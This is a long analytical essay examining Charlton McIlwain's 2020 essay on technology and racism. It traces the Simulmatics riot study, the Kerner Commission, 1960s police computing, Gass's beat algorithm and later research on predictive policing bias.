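# Charlton McIlwain's 2020 essay "Of course technology perpetuates racism. It was designed that way"

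## The essay and its argument

*Of course technology perpetuates racism. It was designed that way* (2020) is an essay of about 1,000 words by Charlton McIlwain, a professor of media, culture and communication at New York University. MIT Technology Review published it on 3 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. McIlwain argues that Americans have used computers against Black people since the 1960s because the officials and institutions that deployed the machines saw Black people as the problem to solve. Most of his evidence concerns the Simulmatics Corporation, a data-analysis company that worked on John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign and, in 1967, sent interviewers into Black neighborhoods after a summer of riots.

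McIlwain came to computing from the study of elections, where he researched how candidates use racial appeals to win votes. In an interview, *Black Participation in the Development of Digital Spaces* (2023), he dates the change to about 2010, when he began to ask whether the internet was "racist fundamentally". Six months before the essay appeared, McIlwain (2019) told a congressional task force on artificial intelligence that he had also served as an expert witness in two federal cases about mortgage lenders who aimed predatory loans at Black and Latino home buyers. His book *Black Software* (2019) is a history of African Americans and computing from the 1960s to Black Lives Matter. It describes how people in power used computers to contain what they saw as a Black threat, and how Black engineers, hobbyists and entrepreneurs used them to make money, build communities and organize. One man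 McIlwain interviewed for the book, William Murrell, first went online in about 1978. The essay covers only how the powerful use computing and includes nobody like Murrell.

Floyd died on 25 May, Memorial Day. Until the video of his killing spread, Sumagaysay (2020) wrote that June, the technology industry had been enjoying "a brief moment of redemption" as people under lockdown worked over Zoom and ordered their groceries through apps. By 1 June the pandemic had killed more than 104,000 people in the United States, and 43 million were out of work, according to New Politics' *Pandemic, Depression, and Authoritarianism*. Black people made up 13 percent of the population but 23 percent of pandemic deaths as of 7 July, Paul Starr wrote in The American Prospect. Later in June IBM's chief executive told Congress that the company opposed face recognition for mass surveillance, and Amazon barred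 police from its own system for a year, two of the retreats that O'Reilly's *Radar trends to watch* (2020) listed. Those companies were pulling back a product, whereas McIlwain had objected earlier that month to the purpose people had given such products in the first place.

### From "two pandemics" to the closing appeal

McIlwain begins with "two pandemics", coronavirus and police brutality. He writes that both disproportionately kill Black and brown people and that technology plays a part in both, through facial recognition, social media and contact tracing (finding the people an infected person has met). He argues that Americans habitually turn to technology for answers, and that those answers tend to hurt more than they help once society "defines, frames, and represents people of color as 'the problem.'"

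McIlwain then gives three present-day examples. He writes that face recognition systems target criminal suspects by skin color, that automated risk profiling disproportionately identifies Latino people as illegal immigrants, and that credit scoring algorithms disproportionately mark Black people as risks and so keep them from homes, loans and jobs. He names no product or agency for any of these. Only the face recognition claim is about how a system picks people out; the other two are about results, which could have several causes. A credit score can measure risk well and still, as the National Consumer Law Center argues in *Past Imperfect* (2016), reflect the country's racial wealth gap. The immigration agency's own risk tool, according to *Weapons of Mass Deportation* (2020), doesn't identify people as illegal immigrants but advises officers whether to release people already in detention.

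The middle of the essay recounts the history of Simulmatics. In 1960 the Democrats worried about Kennedy's support among Black voters and other minorities. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, offered to feed data from past elections into a computer, model how people voted, and predict which policy positions would serve Kennedy best. Pool founded Simulmatics for this work, and Kennedy won. After the riots of 1967, in cities from Birmingham to Rochester, President Lyndon Johnson appointed the National Advisory Commission on Civil Disorders (the Kerner Commission) to explain them. The commission called on Simulmatics, which had been preparing propaganda against the Vietcong.

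McIlwain writes that the company called its work a "media study" as a cover. Three-member teams went into the riot areas and interviewed "strategically important black people", then other residents in barbershops and churches. They asked about news coverage, but they also gathered data on whom people had talked to and how they had moved around the city, including data on toll booths, gas sales and bus routes. McIlwain writes that the political leaders behind the work wanted to trace the flow of information during protests so that they could "identify influencers and decapitate the protests' leadership". He quotes no document to support this charge, the gravest in the essay. He immediately qualifies it, writing that they "didn't accomplish this directly" and did not murder, jail or disappear anyone.

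In McIlwain's account, the damage came indirectly. By the end of the 1960s, he writes, "this kind of information" had helped create criminal justice information systems, the computer systems in which police, courts and prisons store and share records on people and crimes. Those systems spread and laid the foundation for racial profiling and for predictive policing, the use of past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will take part in them. McIlwain counts the imprisonment of millions of Black and brown people as part of the legacy. His wording is looser than it first appears. "This kind of information" could cover almost anything collected about Black neighborhoods in that decade, "helped" could mean a lot or very little, and he does not write that the Simulmatics interviews ended up in any police database.

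McIlwain then returns to 2020. Contact tracing looked benign at first, because the problem was the virus. Then Americans learned that Black, Latino and Indigenous people were falling ill at higher rates, and "we also became a national problem". Here "we" means the people whom the country fears, whereas near the start of the essay it means the people who design the face recognition and the credit scores. McIlwain worries about how soon the police will use the tools of the pandemic against Black protesters, but he reports no case of this.

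McIlwain ends the essay by urging anyone who does not want technology to perpetuate racism to stop conflating crime, violence or disease with Black and brown people. Otherwise, he warns, those people become "the threat we design it to eradicate". He evidently considers this point central, since he repeated the paragraph almost word for word in a talk to technologists at the magazine's EmTech MIT conference, which Brown reports in *3 ways to make technology more equitable*.

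### The argument as premises and a conclusion

McIlwain leaves some of the steps for the reader to supply. With those filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. People build tools to solve problems, and whoever commissions a tool defines the problem.
2. American institutions have defined Black people as a problem.
3. The riot study of 1967 shows them doing so.
4. Information of the kind that the study gathered helped create the police systems that came afterwards.
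5. Therefore the harm will recur, with one technology after another, until the definition of the problem changes.

The argument rests mostly on premises 1 and 2, and the riot study is an instance of both. Premise 4 makes the study a cause of present-day policing, not just an ugly precedent. If a historian disproved premise 4, McIlwain would still have a useful warning from the past, but he could no longer trace present-day policing back to the study.

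Contact tracing does not fit premise 1 well. Health officials wanted it for use against a virus, and the harm McIlwain fears would come later, from police who took it over. He can answer that whoever repurposes a tool also defines a problem, and his opening refers to technology that "we design, repurpose, and deploy". But "designed" is then the wrong word for that case. Other harms do not require a hostile definition of anyone. In his testimony to Congress, McIlwain gave a fairly technical account of algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how a computer system treats or misjudges groups of people, whatever their cause. He traced it to inaccurate or unrepresentative data, wrong inferences, hidden weightings and the lack of a human check. To show what such faults can do, he described MiDAS, a Michigan system for detecting unemployment fraud, without mentioning race. The system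 was wrong 85 percent of the time and led the state to pursue more than 34,000 people.

McIlwain has evidence for premise 2 beyond Simulmatics. In the 2023 interview he said that people in the 1960s explicitly proposed mobilizing computers against "our Negro problem", by which those in power meant Black people who were challenging the racial order. In the conference talk he pointed to a separate commission that Johnson had asked to study law enforcement. Its report, Brown relates, called for automated criminal justice information systems. According to Bunk's book excerpt *The 1960s Experiment That Created Today's Biased Police Surveillance*, the 1965 Watts uprising in Los Angeles "put a face to the problem" for that commission, and Johnson gave it a science and technology task force in the spring of 1966, more than a year before the riots that Simulmatics studied. The date supports premise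 2 but makes premise 4 harder to defend, because Washington was already looking to computers for policing.

McIlwain also said in the interview that the dominant philosophy of computing in the 1960s was "race blind", and that its enthusiasts made no connection between computers and race. This can be consistent with the essay's claim that technology was designed to perpetuate racism, because a government client may have Black unrest in mind while the engineer is thinking about linear programming.

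A finding that McIlwain presented to Congress only partly supports his conclusion. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2019), by Robert Bartlett and three colleagues, compared algorithmic mortgage lending with face-to-face lending. The algorithms discriminated 40 percent less. On balance they did not discriminate in approving loans, though they still charged Black and Latino borrowers more. McIlwain fairly took the remaining gap as evidence that technical repairs leave the underlying racism in place. But changing the tool had also reduced the harm, and he does not say that anyone had redefined the problem first. His conclusion is safest in a modest form, that better tools alone will not end the harm.

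McIlwain's model for a better definition is Roy Wilkins, who headed the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. Wilkins argued in the 1960s that Black people should have a stake in the computing revolution and that computers might let people look at race without bias. Brown quotes McIlwain as saying that if technologists had pursued those questions, "we would find ourselves in a much different situation today". Nobody can test that claim, but it makes clear that McIlwain does not object to computers as such.

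### Three senses of "designed that way"

The title can mean at least three things, and each would take different evidence to prove.

- *Intended harm*: someone built the system in order to disadvantage a racial group. A landlord, say, orders tenant-screening software to keep Black families out of a building.
- *Built-in selection*: the system sorts people by race, or by something that stands in for race, whatever its makers' motives. IBM, for example, developed video software that could search camera footage for people by skin tone.
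- *Problem framing*: the task that people give the system already treats a group as the problem. A city might ask for software to predict which Black neighborhood will riot next.

The IBM case shows why motive and selection need separate names. Type Investigations' *IBM Used NYPD Surveillance Footage to Develop Technology* (2018) describes how the company refined its skin-tone search with footage from New York police cameras. The police department said it had told its testers not to use the feature. Rick Kjeldsen, a former IBM researcher, replied that the company would not have explored such features if the police had said they did not want them. The two sides disagree about who wanted the feature, but the software could sort people by skin tone either way. ABC 17 News' *People of color have a new enemy* quotes Tendayi Achiume, a United Nations special rapporteur on racism, telling the Human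 Rights Council that technology often discriminates even when its developers and users do not intend it to.

The way a problem is framed can perpetuate racism even when the technology makes no errors and its code contains no racial variable. In April 2022, a witness asked Canadian legislators to imagine face recognition that worked equally well on every skin tone, and said that police use of it for surveillance would still be "very racist" (openparliament.ca, 2022).

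McIlwain's argument is closer to the line under his title, which says that stopping the abuse "means looking at the problem differently", than to the title itself. Someone who reads only the title will probably take it as a charge of intended harm. TechTarget's *Does technology increase the problem of racism and discrimination?*, a trade-press summary from that summer, rendered it as "Technology was designed to perpetuate racism". The essay's last paragraph is entirely about problem framing. McIlwain writes there that when people conflate crime or disease with a race, "we risk turning those people into the problems" that technology exists to solve. That is advice for people who mean well, since someone who had set out to harm Black people would have no use for it.

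McIlwain does not always distinguish between the possible meanings of the title. In the abstract of a talk he gave at Microsoft, *Computing Technology as Racial Infrastructure*, he describes a "race-as-problem-tech-as-solution scenario", which is only problem framing. But in the abstract of *Computerize the Race Problem?*, a 2020 conference paper, he writes that the pioneers of computing and their allies in government and industry "conspired" to make racial justice activists the problem their machines would solve, which implies intent. In the essay, only the passage on 1967 comes close to describing a conspiracy. McIlwain alleges a pretext, a hidden purpose and a target there, so if the title is true anywhere in its plainest sense, it must be true of what Simulmatics did in those neighborhoods and of what Johnson's government wanted from the work.

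## What Simulmatics did in 1960 and 1967

The riot study is McIlwain's evidence for premise 3, but his account of the Simulmatics Corporation begins with the 1960 election. Ed Greenfield, a Madison Avenue advertising man, founded the company in New York in February 1959. McIlwain wrongly credits its founding to Ithiel de Sola Pool, who became one of its leading researchers.

### The 480 voter types

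The company built a model called the People Machine for the Kennedy campaign. Its researchers divided American voters into 480 types, such as working-class white Protestant women in northern cities, and used past opinion polls to estimate what each type thought about the issues of the day. A program running on an IBM 704 computer then predicted how each type would respond if Kennedy took a given position. An analyst could add up the responses to estimate whether the position would win more votes than it lost. The company advised Kennedy that he stood to gain by speaking out in favor of civil rights. This result suited the company, which had hoped to persuade the campaign of that.

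Kennedy's victory doesn't show that the model worked, though McIlwain writes of Pool, "He succeeded, Kennedy was elected." That would take evidence that the advice led Kennedy to do something he would not have done anyway, and that it changed votes. Democrats had little need of an IBM 704 to learn that Black voters cared about civil rights. In *If Then* (2020), her history of the company, the Harvard historian Jill Lepore judges that most of the machine's results were "common sense".

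Much of the machine's fame came from an article published in Harper's Magazine after the election. Its author posed as a freelance writer but worked for Simulmatics. Many people worried that a computer had manipulated the election, and the company used the publicity to sell shares to the public in 1961. McIlwain repeats the company's promotional claims about the machine, though he has every reason to distrust Simulmatics.

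The 1960 work also does not fit well into a history of computers used against Black people. Kennedy was weak among Black voters, and the company proposed offering them something they wanted. The campaign may have cared more about their votes than their rights, but the model treated every other type of voter the same way, including white Protestant women.

### From Saigon to the riot cities

McIlwain connects the election to the riots through Simulmatics' propaganda work in Vietnam. The company worked there for the Pentagon's research agency from 1966, mostly on studies meant to help others win over the population. Few of its staff spoke Vietnamese, so they relied on University of Saigon students to talk to the people they were studying. In one project they gave psychological tests to look for a typical villager's outlook, which they hoped would help in designing propaganda. In another they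 recruited villagers in two provinces to send in detailed reports on what their neighbors thought. Complaints about the work accumulated, and the agency ended all the company's projects in late 1967.

The network of village informants is a precedent for what McIlwain alleges happened in the United States. It shows that Simulmatics was willing to gather that kind of information for a government, but not that anyone asked it to do so in Detroit.

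The commission's request was narrower, at least on paper. In the company's final report of 1 February, *News Media Coverage of the 1967 Urban Riots*, Sol Chaneles (1968) called the mandate "straightforward and precisely circumscribed". The commission mainly asked how television and newspapers had covered the riots and the race relations behind them. Secondarily, it asked how audiences had reacted and how they believed the coverage had affected the riots.

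McIlwain writes that President Johnson "was eager to deploy" Simulmatics' technology against a domestic threat. The commission's memos on the $221,000 contract describe a more ordinary purchase. In October 1967 its executive director, David Ginsburg, told the commissioners that he was negotiating with the company for a study of news coverage in 22 cities. Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, was coordinating the work and wanted early results for a weekend conference with editors and broadcasters that November. Nobody in the memos attributes the idea to Johnson, but a president's private wishes would not necessarily appear in administrative papers.

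### What the study found

For the main part of the study, researchers collected news coverage from 15 cities, including Detroit, Newark, Tampa and Rochester, from three days before each city's riot to three days after it. This gave them 955 television sequences, 802 from local stations, and 3,779 newspaper articles. At least three people watched each piece of film and recorded who appeared, what they were doing and how calm or emotional the scene was. The company then put the results on punch cards and cross-tabulated them by computer. This is the only computing that Chaneles describes, and it processed facts about journalism, which is awkward for an essay about technology.

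The researchers classed 494 of the television sequences as calm and 262 as emotional. Only 4.8 percent of the footage showed rioting, while about three quarters showed cleanup and normal activity, police and troops at work, or interviews. Television coverage still tended to present the riots as confrontations between Black and white people that called for law enforcement, more than as a response to conditions in the slums. Newspaper coverage was also restrained, although two thirds of the stories that made predictions forecast more violence.

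Alvin Spivak, the commission's director of information, did not trust these numbers when he saw an interim version. The researchers counted a fire as rioting only if the film showed somebody setting it, and they had found a single instance of rioting in all the network footage from 15 cities. "I just don't believe it," Spivak wrote on 23 December 1967. He also pointed out that the researchers had looked at newsreel footage without considering what the announcers said over it. Chaneles promised to deal with this, and for the final report the researchers checked scripts and station logs and counted nine instances on the networks.

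Thomas Hrach, a journalism professor at the University of Memphis, later reexamined the data. He found that the commission had mentioned them only briefly in its report, and he argues that they point to a more direct connection between television and the riots than the commission acknowledged. His conclusion is open to dispute, but Simulmatics did a large amount of media research that he could still use decades later. This counts against the idea that the media study was only a cover.

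The interviews that concern McIlwain were the smaller part. Simulmatics sent teams of three, each with two Black members and one white, to Detroit, Milwaukee, Cincinnati, Tampa, Newark, Atlanta and New Haven. They interviewed 567 Black people and 191 white people without a fixed questionnaire. Some interviews were brief and took place in taxis, pool halls, barbershops and bus terminals, while longer ones took place in homes and occasionally in churches. According to Chaneles, the teams wanted to know whether reporters had been fair, which media had done best and worst, whether coverage had helped the riots spread, and whether it matched what people had seen.

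Seventy-nine percent of the Black interviewees had heard about the riots by word of mouth, and the rest from television or radio. In Newark's Central Ward, the researchers found one newsstand within a 22-block walk. Most Black interviewees thought the news media had prolonged and intensified the rioting. They said they had seen false arrests, police brutality, excessive force by the National Guard in Detroit, and white "vigilantes" joining in, and complained that television had shown none of it. They also had not seen reports of Black residents who helped the injured or tried to calm things down. The white interviewees mostly thought the coverage had been fair and accurate.

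McIlwain says the teams asked people about news coverage, but he doesn't report their answers. The omission is odd because the answers support his view of the police. Whatever their other purposes, the interviews gave a presidential commission the opinions of hundreds of Black residents, including complaints about official violence.

### "A large-scale surveillance campaign"

McIlwain's description of the teams and their interview locations closely matches the final report. The teams also interviewed doctors, lawyers and community leaders at length, which is probably what he means by "strategically important black people", though "strategically" is his own word. "Large-scale" is too strong for 758 interviews in seven cities, and in Tampa the team spoke to 22 people.

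Spivak's memo of 23 December is again the best evidence that the teams went beyond the news media. He had read several of the field teams' reports and found them "interesting, well done, and sometimes even fascinating", but he thought they added little to what the commission's own investigators already knew. He wrote that the material "roams far afield" and had revived his suspicion that "the real effort here was to hold a Little Riot Commission investigation".

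This gives McIlwain some support. If the reports strayed far from the media, they may well have covered how people moved around during the unrest and whom they talked to, as he writes. But Spivak accused the company of duplicating the commission's work, not of spying. In an interview, he said of the company, "I just felt they didn't know what the hell they were doing."

Spivak's failure to mention a secret purpose also doesn't prove that there was none. He opened the same memo by complaining that he was the contract's "project officer" only on paper and usually learned of decisions after other people had made them. In November he had gone to New York to see the company's operation, and had then insisted on receiving copies of its reports. Colleagues who kept him so poorly informed would have been unlikely to tell him about a hidden plan.

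The more specific claims are harder to support. Chaneles does not mention toll booths, gasoline sales or data on bus routes. His report mentions buses and bus terminals only as places where the teams held interviews. He describes no attempt to identify protest leaders so that someone could remove them, and neither do the commission's memos on the contract. McIlwain's evidence, if it exists, is most likely to be in the field reports that Spivak read or in the sources for his book *Black Software*. The field reports could easily contain remarks about toll booths and gas stations, since people describing a riot talk about roads and shops. But a plan to remove the leaders remains an inference without an instruction from Johnson or an aide, or a record of someone passing names to the police.

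A few documented details give McIlwain's account some support. The 79 percent figure describes how information traveled, which he says officials wanted to trace, although it is a total and identifies nobody. The researchers also sorted the Black leaders who appeared on television into celebrities, moderates and radicals, and found that moderates appeared on local stations about three times as often as radicals. For the November conference, Chayes proposed a session on "agitators" who used press coverage to stir up trouble, and on whether reporters could cover the news "yet avoid creating public figures out of fringe agitators". So the people who commissioned the study did worry about Black radicals with a following, but the response Chayes proposed to discuss was giving them less publicity.

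McIlwain could have found stronger evidence by looking at the commission instead of its contractor. The LBJ Presidential Library's *Records of the National Advisory Commission on Civil Disorders (Embargoed Series)* (2022), a list of folder titles, shows that the commission's Office of Investigation kept individual files on Martin Luther King Jr., Stokely Carmichael, Ella Baker, H. Rap Brown and dozens of other activists. The King and Carmichael files were secret. The office also held a card index of names, arrest records from many cities, a folder on automatic data processing, and FBI reports on two of the main civil rights organizations, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality.

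The titles alone do not show what officials did with the files. The office also kept files on the Ku Klux Klan and on white supremacists such as J. B. Stoner, so it was not watching only Black activists. None of the titles mentions Simulmatics. But unlike the final report on the media study, they are direct evidence that a federal body investigating the riots collected intelligence on Black leaders by name. Johnson's government had the FBI to collect such intelligence and did not need Simulmatics, a struggling data company that was interviewing people in pool halls about the evening news.

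### What the commission concluded

A plan to stop riots by removing their leaders assumes that the riots had leaders. *Rumor Has It*, an academic paper on the commission's report, mentions opinion surveys suggesting that more than 70 percent of white Americans thought the riots were organized. The commission came to disagree. At a press briefing on 10 January 1968, three weeks before Simulmatics delivered its final report, the commission's chairman, Governor Otto Kerner of Illinois, said there was "no intelligence, no indication, no fact" to suggest that anyone had planned them. His statement makes the commission an unlikely partner in such a plan, though others in Washington may have kept looking for ringleaders.

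The biggest omission from McIlwain's account is the published conclusion of the National Advisory Commission on Civil Disorders (1968). Johnson had asked the commission what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again. It answered that the country was "moving toward two societies, one black, one white", as History Matters' *The Communications Media, Ironically, Have Failed to Communicate* quotes it, and it held white racism responsible. It wrote of the ghetto: "White institutions created it, white institutions maintain it ..." A commissioner repeated that passage in an article in Click Americana's *The Kerner Report, a groundbreaking 1968 study of racism in America*, and defended singling out racism as the essential point. At the January briefing, Kerner had said that the best antidote was to change people's attitudes, which "will not cost a penny". McIlwain ends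 his essay with much the same advice.

The commission's main conclusion directly contradicts the impression the essay gives, that the commission saw Black people as the problem. This is a serious exception to premise 2. McIlwain can reply that the conclusion changed little, because Johnson ignored the report. He can also reply that the commission did not stick to one definition of the problem, and the report supports him on this.

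According to *Kerner Commission*, a page from a University of Michigan history project on policing, the National Advisory Commission on Civil Disorders described "indiscriminate stops and searches" of Black people as common practice and found that offending officers faced "no real sanctions". It recommended clear rules on the use of force, more Black officers and a fair way to handle complaints. But it also wanted federal money for police forces, and it added a supplement on how to control disorder. The commission relied heavily on police and military advisers for its chapter on that subject. One was Daryl Gates of the Los Angeles police, who had been a field commander during the Watts riot.

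The supplement recommended that police departments set up full-time intelligence units to collect and analyze information on potential and actual disorders. The units would use undercover officers and informants, and would also draw on community leaders and organizations in the ghetto. The commission was openly proposing the kind of surveillance that McIlwain presents as the secret purpose of a media study. He does not mention this proposal in his essay, although it supports his case better than anything in the Simulmatics report.

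## From riot research to police databases and predictive policing

Premise 4, read plainly, gets the order of events wrong. The FBI opened its National Crime Information Center, a computer file of stolen cars, stolen guns and wanted people, at the beginning of 1967, months before the riots that Simulmatics studied. The name McIlwain gives the later police computers is also older than the riots. "Criminal Justice Information Systems" is the title of a chapter in the *Task Force Report* (1967), which the Institute for Defense Analyses, a military research institute, prepared for President Johnson's crime commission, mostly in the summer and fall of 1966.

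The interviews therefore cannot have given anyone the idea. They could still have ended up in a police computer, but neither the company's final report nor the Kerner Commission's memos on the contract mention giving material to the police.

In *Black Software*, McIlwain makes a different and more careful claim. He writes that the results were "ultimately buried alongside the commission's report", and that hiring Simulmatics mattered because it "legitimized and normalized" the idea that a computer could model human behavior and so manipulate it. That kind of influence is hard to prove or refute, but the crime commission's engineers were already building mathematical models of patrols and courts in 1966, borrowing from military command systems. In a talk about the book, McIlwain himself dates "the very foundations of predictive policing" to the mid-1960s.

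A common origin for the riot study and the police databases explains the record better. Simulmatics and the Institute for Defense Analyses both worked for the Pentagon, and Johnson's government turned to both for help with trouble in American cities. *"R & D" For the Homefront War*, a critique from the left, calls the institute a "university-sponsored military think-tank" and treats its report as the launch of a campaign to apply military research to crime at home. On this reading, some of the same fears and the same research establishment produced both the study and the databases, and the study did not lead to the databases.

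### The crime commission's plan

Johnson created the crime commission in July 1965, when reported crime was rising sharply, as *Police and computer technology* (1979) recounts. The Watts uprising began a few weeks later, so it cannot have been the original reason for the commission, though it may have influenced the members' thinking afterward. The commission's science and technology task force concentrated on seven crimes, from homicide to car theft, and gave "only limited attention" to public disorder, but it did plan for riots and proposed emergency command centers with scrambled radios.

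In the excerpt Bunk published, McIlwain writes that the president appointed Saul Gass, an IBM mathematician, to lead the task force. The task force's preface names Alfred Blumstein as its director and lists Gass as the staff member for police operations. The discrepancy matters a little because McIlwain treats the whole project as an expression of Gass's views.

The task force proposed a national file that officers could use to find out within minutes whether a car was stolen or a person was wanted. It also proposed a national directory of people's arrests for serious offenses and the courts' decisions. States could keep fuller records, including schooling and employment, for judges and prison officials. Local police would use computers to study crime patterns and assign patrols. The Institute for Defense Analyses suggested that a computer might eventually analyze a crime "to suggest possible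 suspects".

Its staff also warned that computers would remove the protection people had when paper files were hard to search. They wanted old records purged and a way for people to correct errors. They reported that in 35 percent of cases the FBI's record of an arrest lacked the court's decision, so an arrest could count against someone whom a court had cleared. These omissions do most harm to whichever group the police arrest most readily. According to McIlwain, Roy Wilkins had a similar fear at the time, that white Americans' existing association of Black people with crime would enter a powerful computer as data.

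The task force wanted a federal research program that would reach about $60 million a year, and in 1968 Congress created the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration, which gave police forces grants for equipment, including computers. The historian Elizabeth Hinton, in *From the War on Poverty to the War on Crime* (2016), argues that federal officials of this period saw Black city neighborhoods as the source of crime and paid for ever closer policing of them. Her history supports premise 2 even without the evidence about Simulmatics. According to course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, reformers also often turned to data because they wanted policing to be fairer and more accountable.

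### The Police Beat Algorithm

*On the division of police districts into patrol beats*, which Gass presented at a computing conference in 1968, describes the method that McIlwain calls the Police Beat Algorithm. The method addresses the administrative problem of dividing the map among a department's fixed number of patrol cars on a shift so that each car has about the same amount of work.

1. *Weight the recorded incidents.* Gass took his weights from the International Association of Chiefs of Police, which gave 4 points to each of the seven serious crimes, 3 to other offenses and fewer to such things as traffic accidents.
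2. *Add up the workload of each small area.* A census tract with ten burglaries and five minor offenses scores 10 × 4 + 5 × 3 = 55.
3. *Work out the average.* If the tracts of a city add up to 5,800 points and it has 58 cars, each car's beat should come to roughly 100.
4. *Draw the beats.* The program picks a central tract for each beat and assigns the other tracts to these centers. It looks for the arrangement with the smallest total of workload × (distance from the center)², while keeping every beat's workload within set limits around the average. Squaring the distance discourages long, thin beats. A further routine adjusts beats whose tracts do not touch.

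Gass adapted the procedure from a program for drawing electoral districts of equal population without gerrymandering. He tried it on Cleveland's 1966 records, which covered 205 tracts and 58 beats. In one police district, the nine existing beats had between 186 and 571 serious crimes each, while the program's beats had between 373 and 478. For this trial he used plain counts of serious crimes instead of weighted scores, and he also tried population, area, and crime multiplied by each of them.

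None of these measures is racial. Thompson, in *Computing Fear in Black and Brown Communities*, reports that the designers calculated normal crime levels separately for Black and white residents, but Gass's equations contain no such step. The program also did not pick out suspects, which Gass listed as a separate problem for future research. It did not forecast crime either, since it used the previous year's totals. For forecasting, Gass pointed to R. F. Crowther's work on police staffing in St. Louis, which is arguably a closer precursor to predictive policing.

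Still, a method like this can build past policing patterns into patrol assignments. When every beat has the same amount of recorded crime, beats are smaller where recorded crime is dense, so those streets see more patrol cars. If officers have been quicker to stop and arrest people in Black neighborhoods, the program will keep sending more officers there, even without a racial variable. McIlwain calls the algorithm the "cornerstone" of today's surveillance infrastructure. A conference paper about dividing up police work in Cleveland is limited support for such a broad claim, but the mechanism he identifies is real.

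The task force had already noticed a flaw in assigning officers by recorded crime, as Los Angeles did with a weighted formula. Its staff gave the example of one precinct with 1,000 crimes and another with 600. The formula sends officers to the first, but if an extra officer would prevent 10 crimes there and 50 in the second, the department should send the officer to the second. The staff also warned that because more crime leads to more officers, it is hard to tell from statistics what the officers achieve. They did not raise the possibility that more officers record more crime.

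### Kansas City

Kansas City, Missouri, would give McIlwain a better example than the riot study of a case involving both Black protest and police computing. In April 1968 the city's schools stayed open during Martin Luther King Jr.'s funeral, and students walked out and marched to City Hall. Police fired tear gas, and riots followed. Kalat writes in *Nervous System* that the police killed five Black men and a teenager, none of them armed. On 1 July the department launched ALERT, a computer system that gave officers answers by radio within ten seconds and linked to the FBI's computer in Washington.

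The police probably wanted ALERT before the riots, although Kalat presents it as a response to them. The city can hardly have planned, bought and installed such a system in under three months. The riots may have made it easier to justify.

Kalat also writes that the department combined ALERT's records with Gass's method. In one experiment, from October 1972 to September 1973, it compared five beats that kept their usual patrols, five that had almost none except in response to calls, and five that had two or three times the usual number. The researchers found no difference in serious crime or in how safe residents felt. In another experiment, officers who concentrated on high-crime places or on suspected offenders did no better than the usual mix of units.

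The department nevertheless ran a Christmas campaign against robbery soon afterwards, flooding mostly Black neighborhoods with patrols, undercover officers and informants. Robberies fell 27 percent from the year before. The drop is weak evidence that the campaign worked because there was no comparison area, but the choice of neighborhoods fits McIlwain's argument well.

It is less clear how much the computer itself harmed Black residents. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) call its effects "particularly devastating" for Black people in the city, but they give no figures for stops or arrests before and after its introduction. They say the computer used the race of people under arrest as well as the location of crimes. McIlwain writes in *Black Software* that such systems began turning Black people into "abstract data", which is a subtler harm. He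 adds that police officials probably did not anticipate what they were committing themselves to, so Kansas City is a poor example of intended harm.

### How a feedback loop works

Suppose two areas have 100 offenses a year each, and a police department, out of habit, sends 60 patrols to the first and 40 to the second. Officers record crime in proportion to how much they patrol, so they record 60 offenses in the first area and 40 in the second. If the chief then assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stays at 60:40 indefinitely, and no one can tell from the records that both areas have the same number of offenses.

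If the chief sends every patrol to whichever area has more recorded crime, the split becomes 100:0 at once, and the second area's 100 offenses no longer appear in the records.

Gass's beats behave like the 60:40 case. Each beat has one car and the same amount of recorded crime, so cars are spread in proportion to recorded crime, which preserves an old imbalance but does not enlarge it. Software that picks only the few worst spots is closer to the 100:0 case. Danielle Ensign and colleagues proved a version of this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), showing that a system that learns from what its own patrols discover can keep sending police back to the same area whatever the true crime rates. They also showed that it helps to give less weight to crimes found where patrols are already heavy.

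The loop depends on the assumption that police find crime only by looking for it. That is nearly true of drug possession but much less true of burglary, which victims report wherever they live. Patrols may also deter offenders, which would reduce recorded crime in areas with more patrols.

### What researchers found about predictive policing

Predictive policing became a commercial product in the 2010s. Some systems list people at high risk of committing a crime or becoming a victim of one, while others mark places on a map. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the best-known place-based system, PredPol, from an algorithm for predicting earthquake aftershocks and released it in 2011, according to The Markup (2021). Its mathematics has no obvious connection to Gass's work. The criminal justice information systems of the 1960s laid its foundation in the limited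 sense that they supplied crime records a computer could read, which PredPol needs. Broussard, a data journalist, adds that police managers who had learned to treat crime figures as objective were ready to trust models built on them.

PredPol's makers marketed the software as a way to reduce bias. In June 2020, the month of McIlwain's essay, PredPol's marketing manager presented it as a response to the killing of George Floyd and promised "less bias, more transparency, and more accountability", according to The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020).

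Kristian Lum and William Isaac had given reasons for doubt in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes that police had recorded in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. But this was a simulation using drug crimes, the kind most prone to feedback, and PredPol's customers mostly used the software for other crimes.

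The best evidence on the other side comes from a field trial in Los Angeles. Each day, researchers randomly chose whether officers received patrol maps from the algorithm or from a human crime analyst. George Mohler and colleagues (2015) reported that the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts, and that patrols using its maps cut crime by an average of 7.4 percent. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and Mohler found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the share of arrests from each racial and ethnic group. Police made more arrests at the places the algorithm picked, but the number was not higher once the researchers adjusted for the higher crime there.

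Random assignment makes this a stronger design than a simulation. Brantingham and Mohler also co-founded PredPol, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the trial. A more important limitation is that the trial compared the algorithm with human analysts. If both relied on the same skewed records, both would send officers to the same sorts of neighborhood, and the trial would find no difference. The trial is good evidence that the software did not make arrests more unequal than existing practice, but it provides little evidence about whether existing practice was fair.

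The Markup examined predictions that the company had left exposed online. Numlock News quotes one of the journalists as saying they found about 8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions. They analyzed 5.9 million of them, for 38 jurisdictions, and found that the predictions fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighborhoods. Singal, in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*, objected that they had not checked whether the predictions were any good. If more people in those neighborhoods were victims of crime, they might need more patrols.

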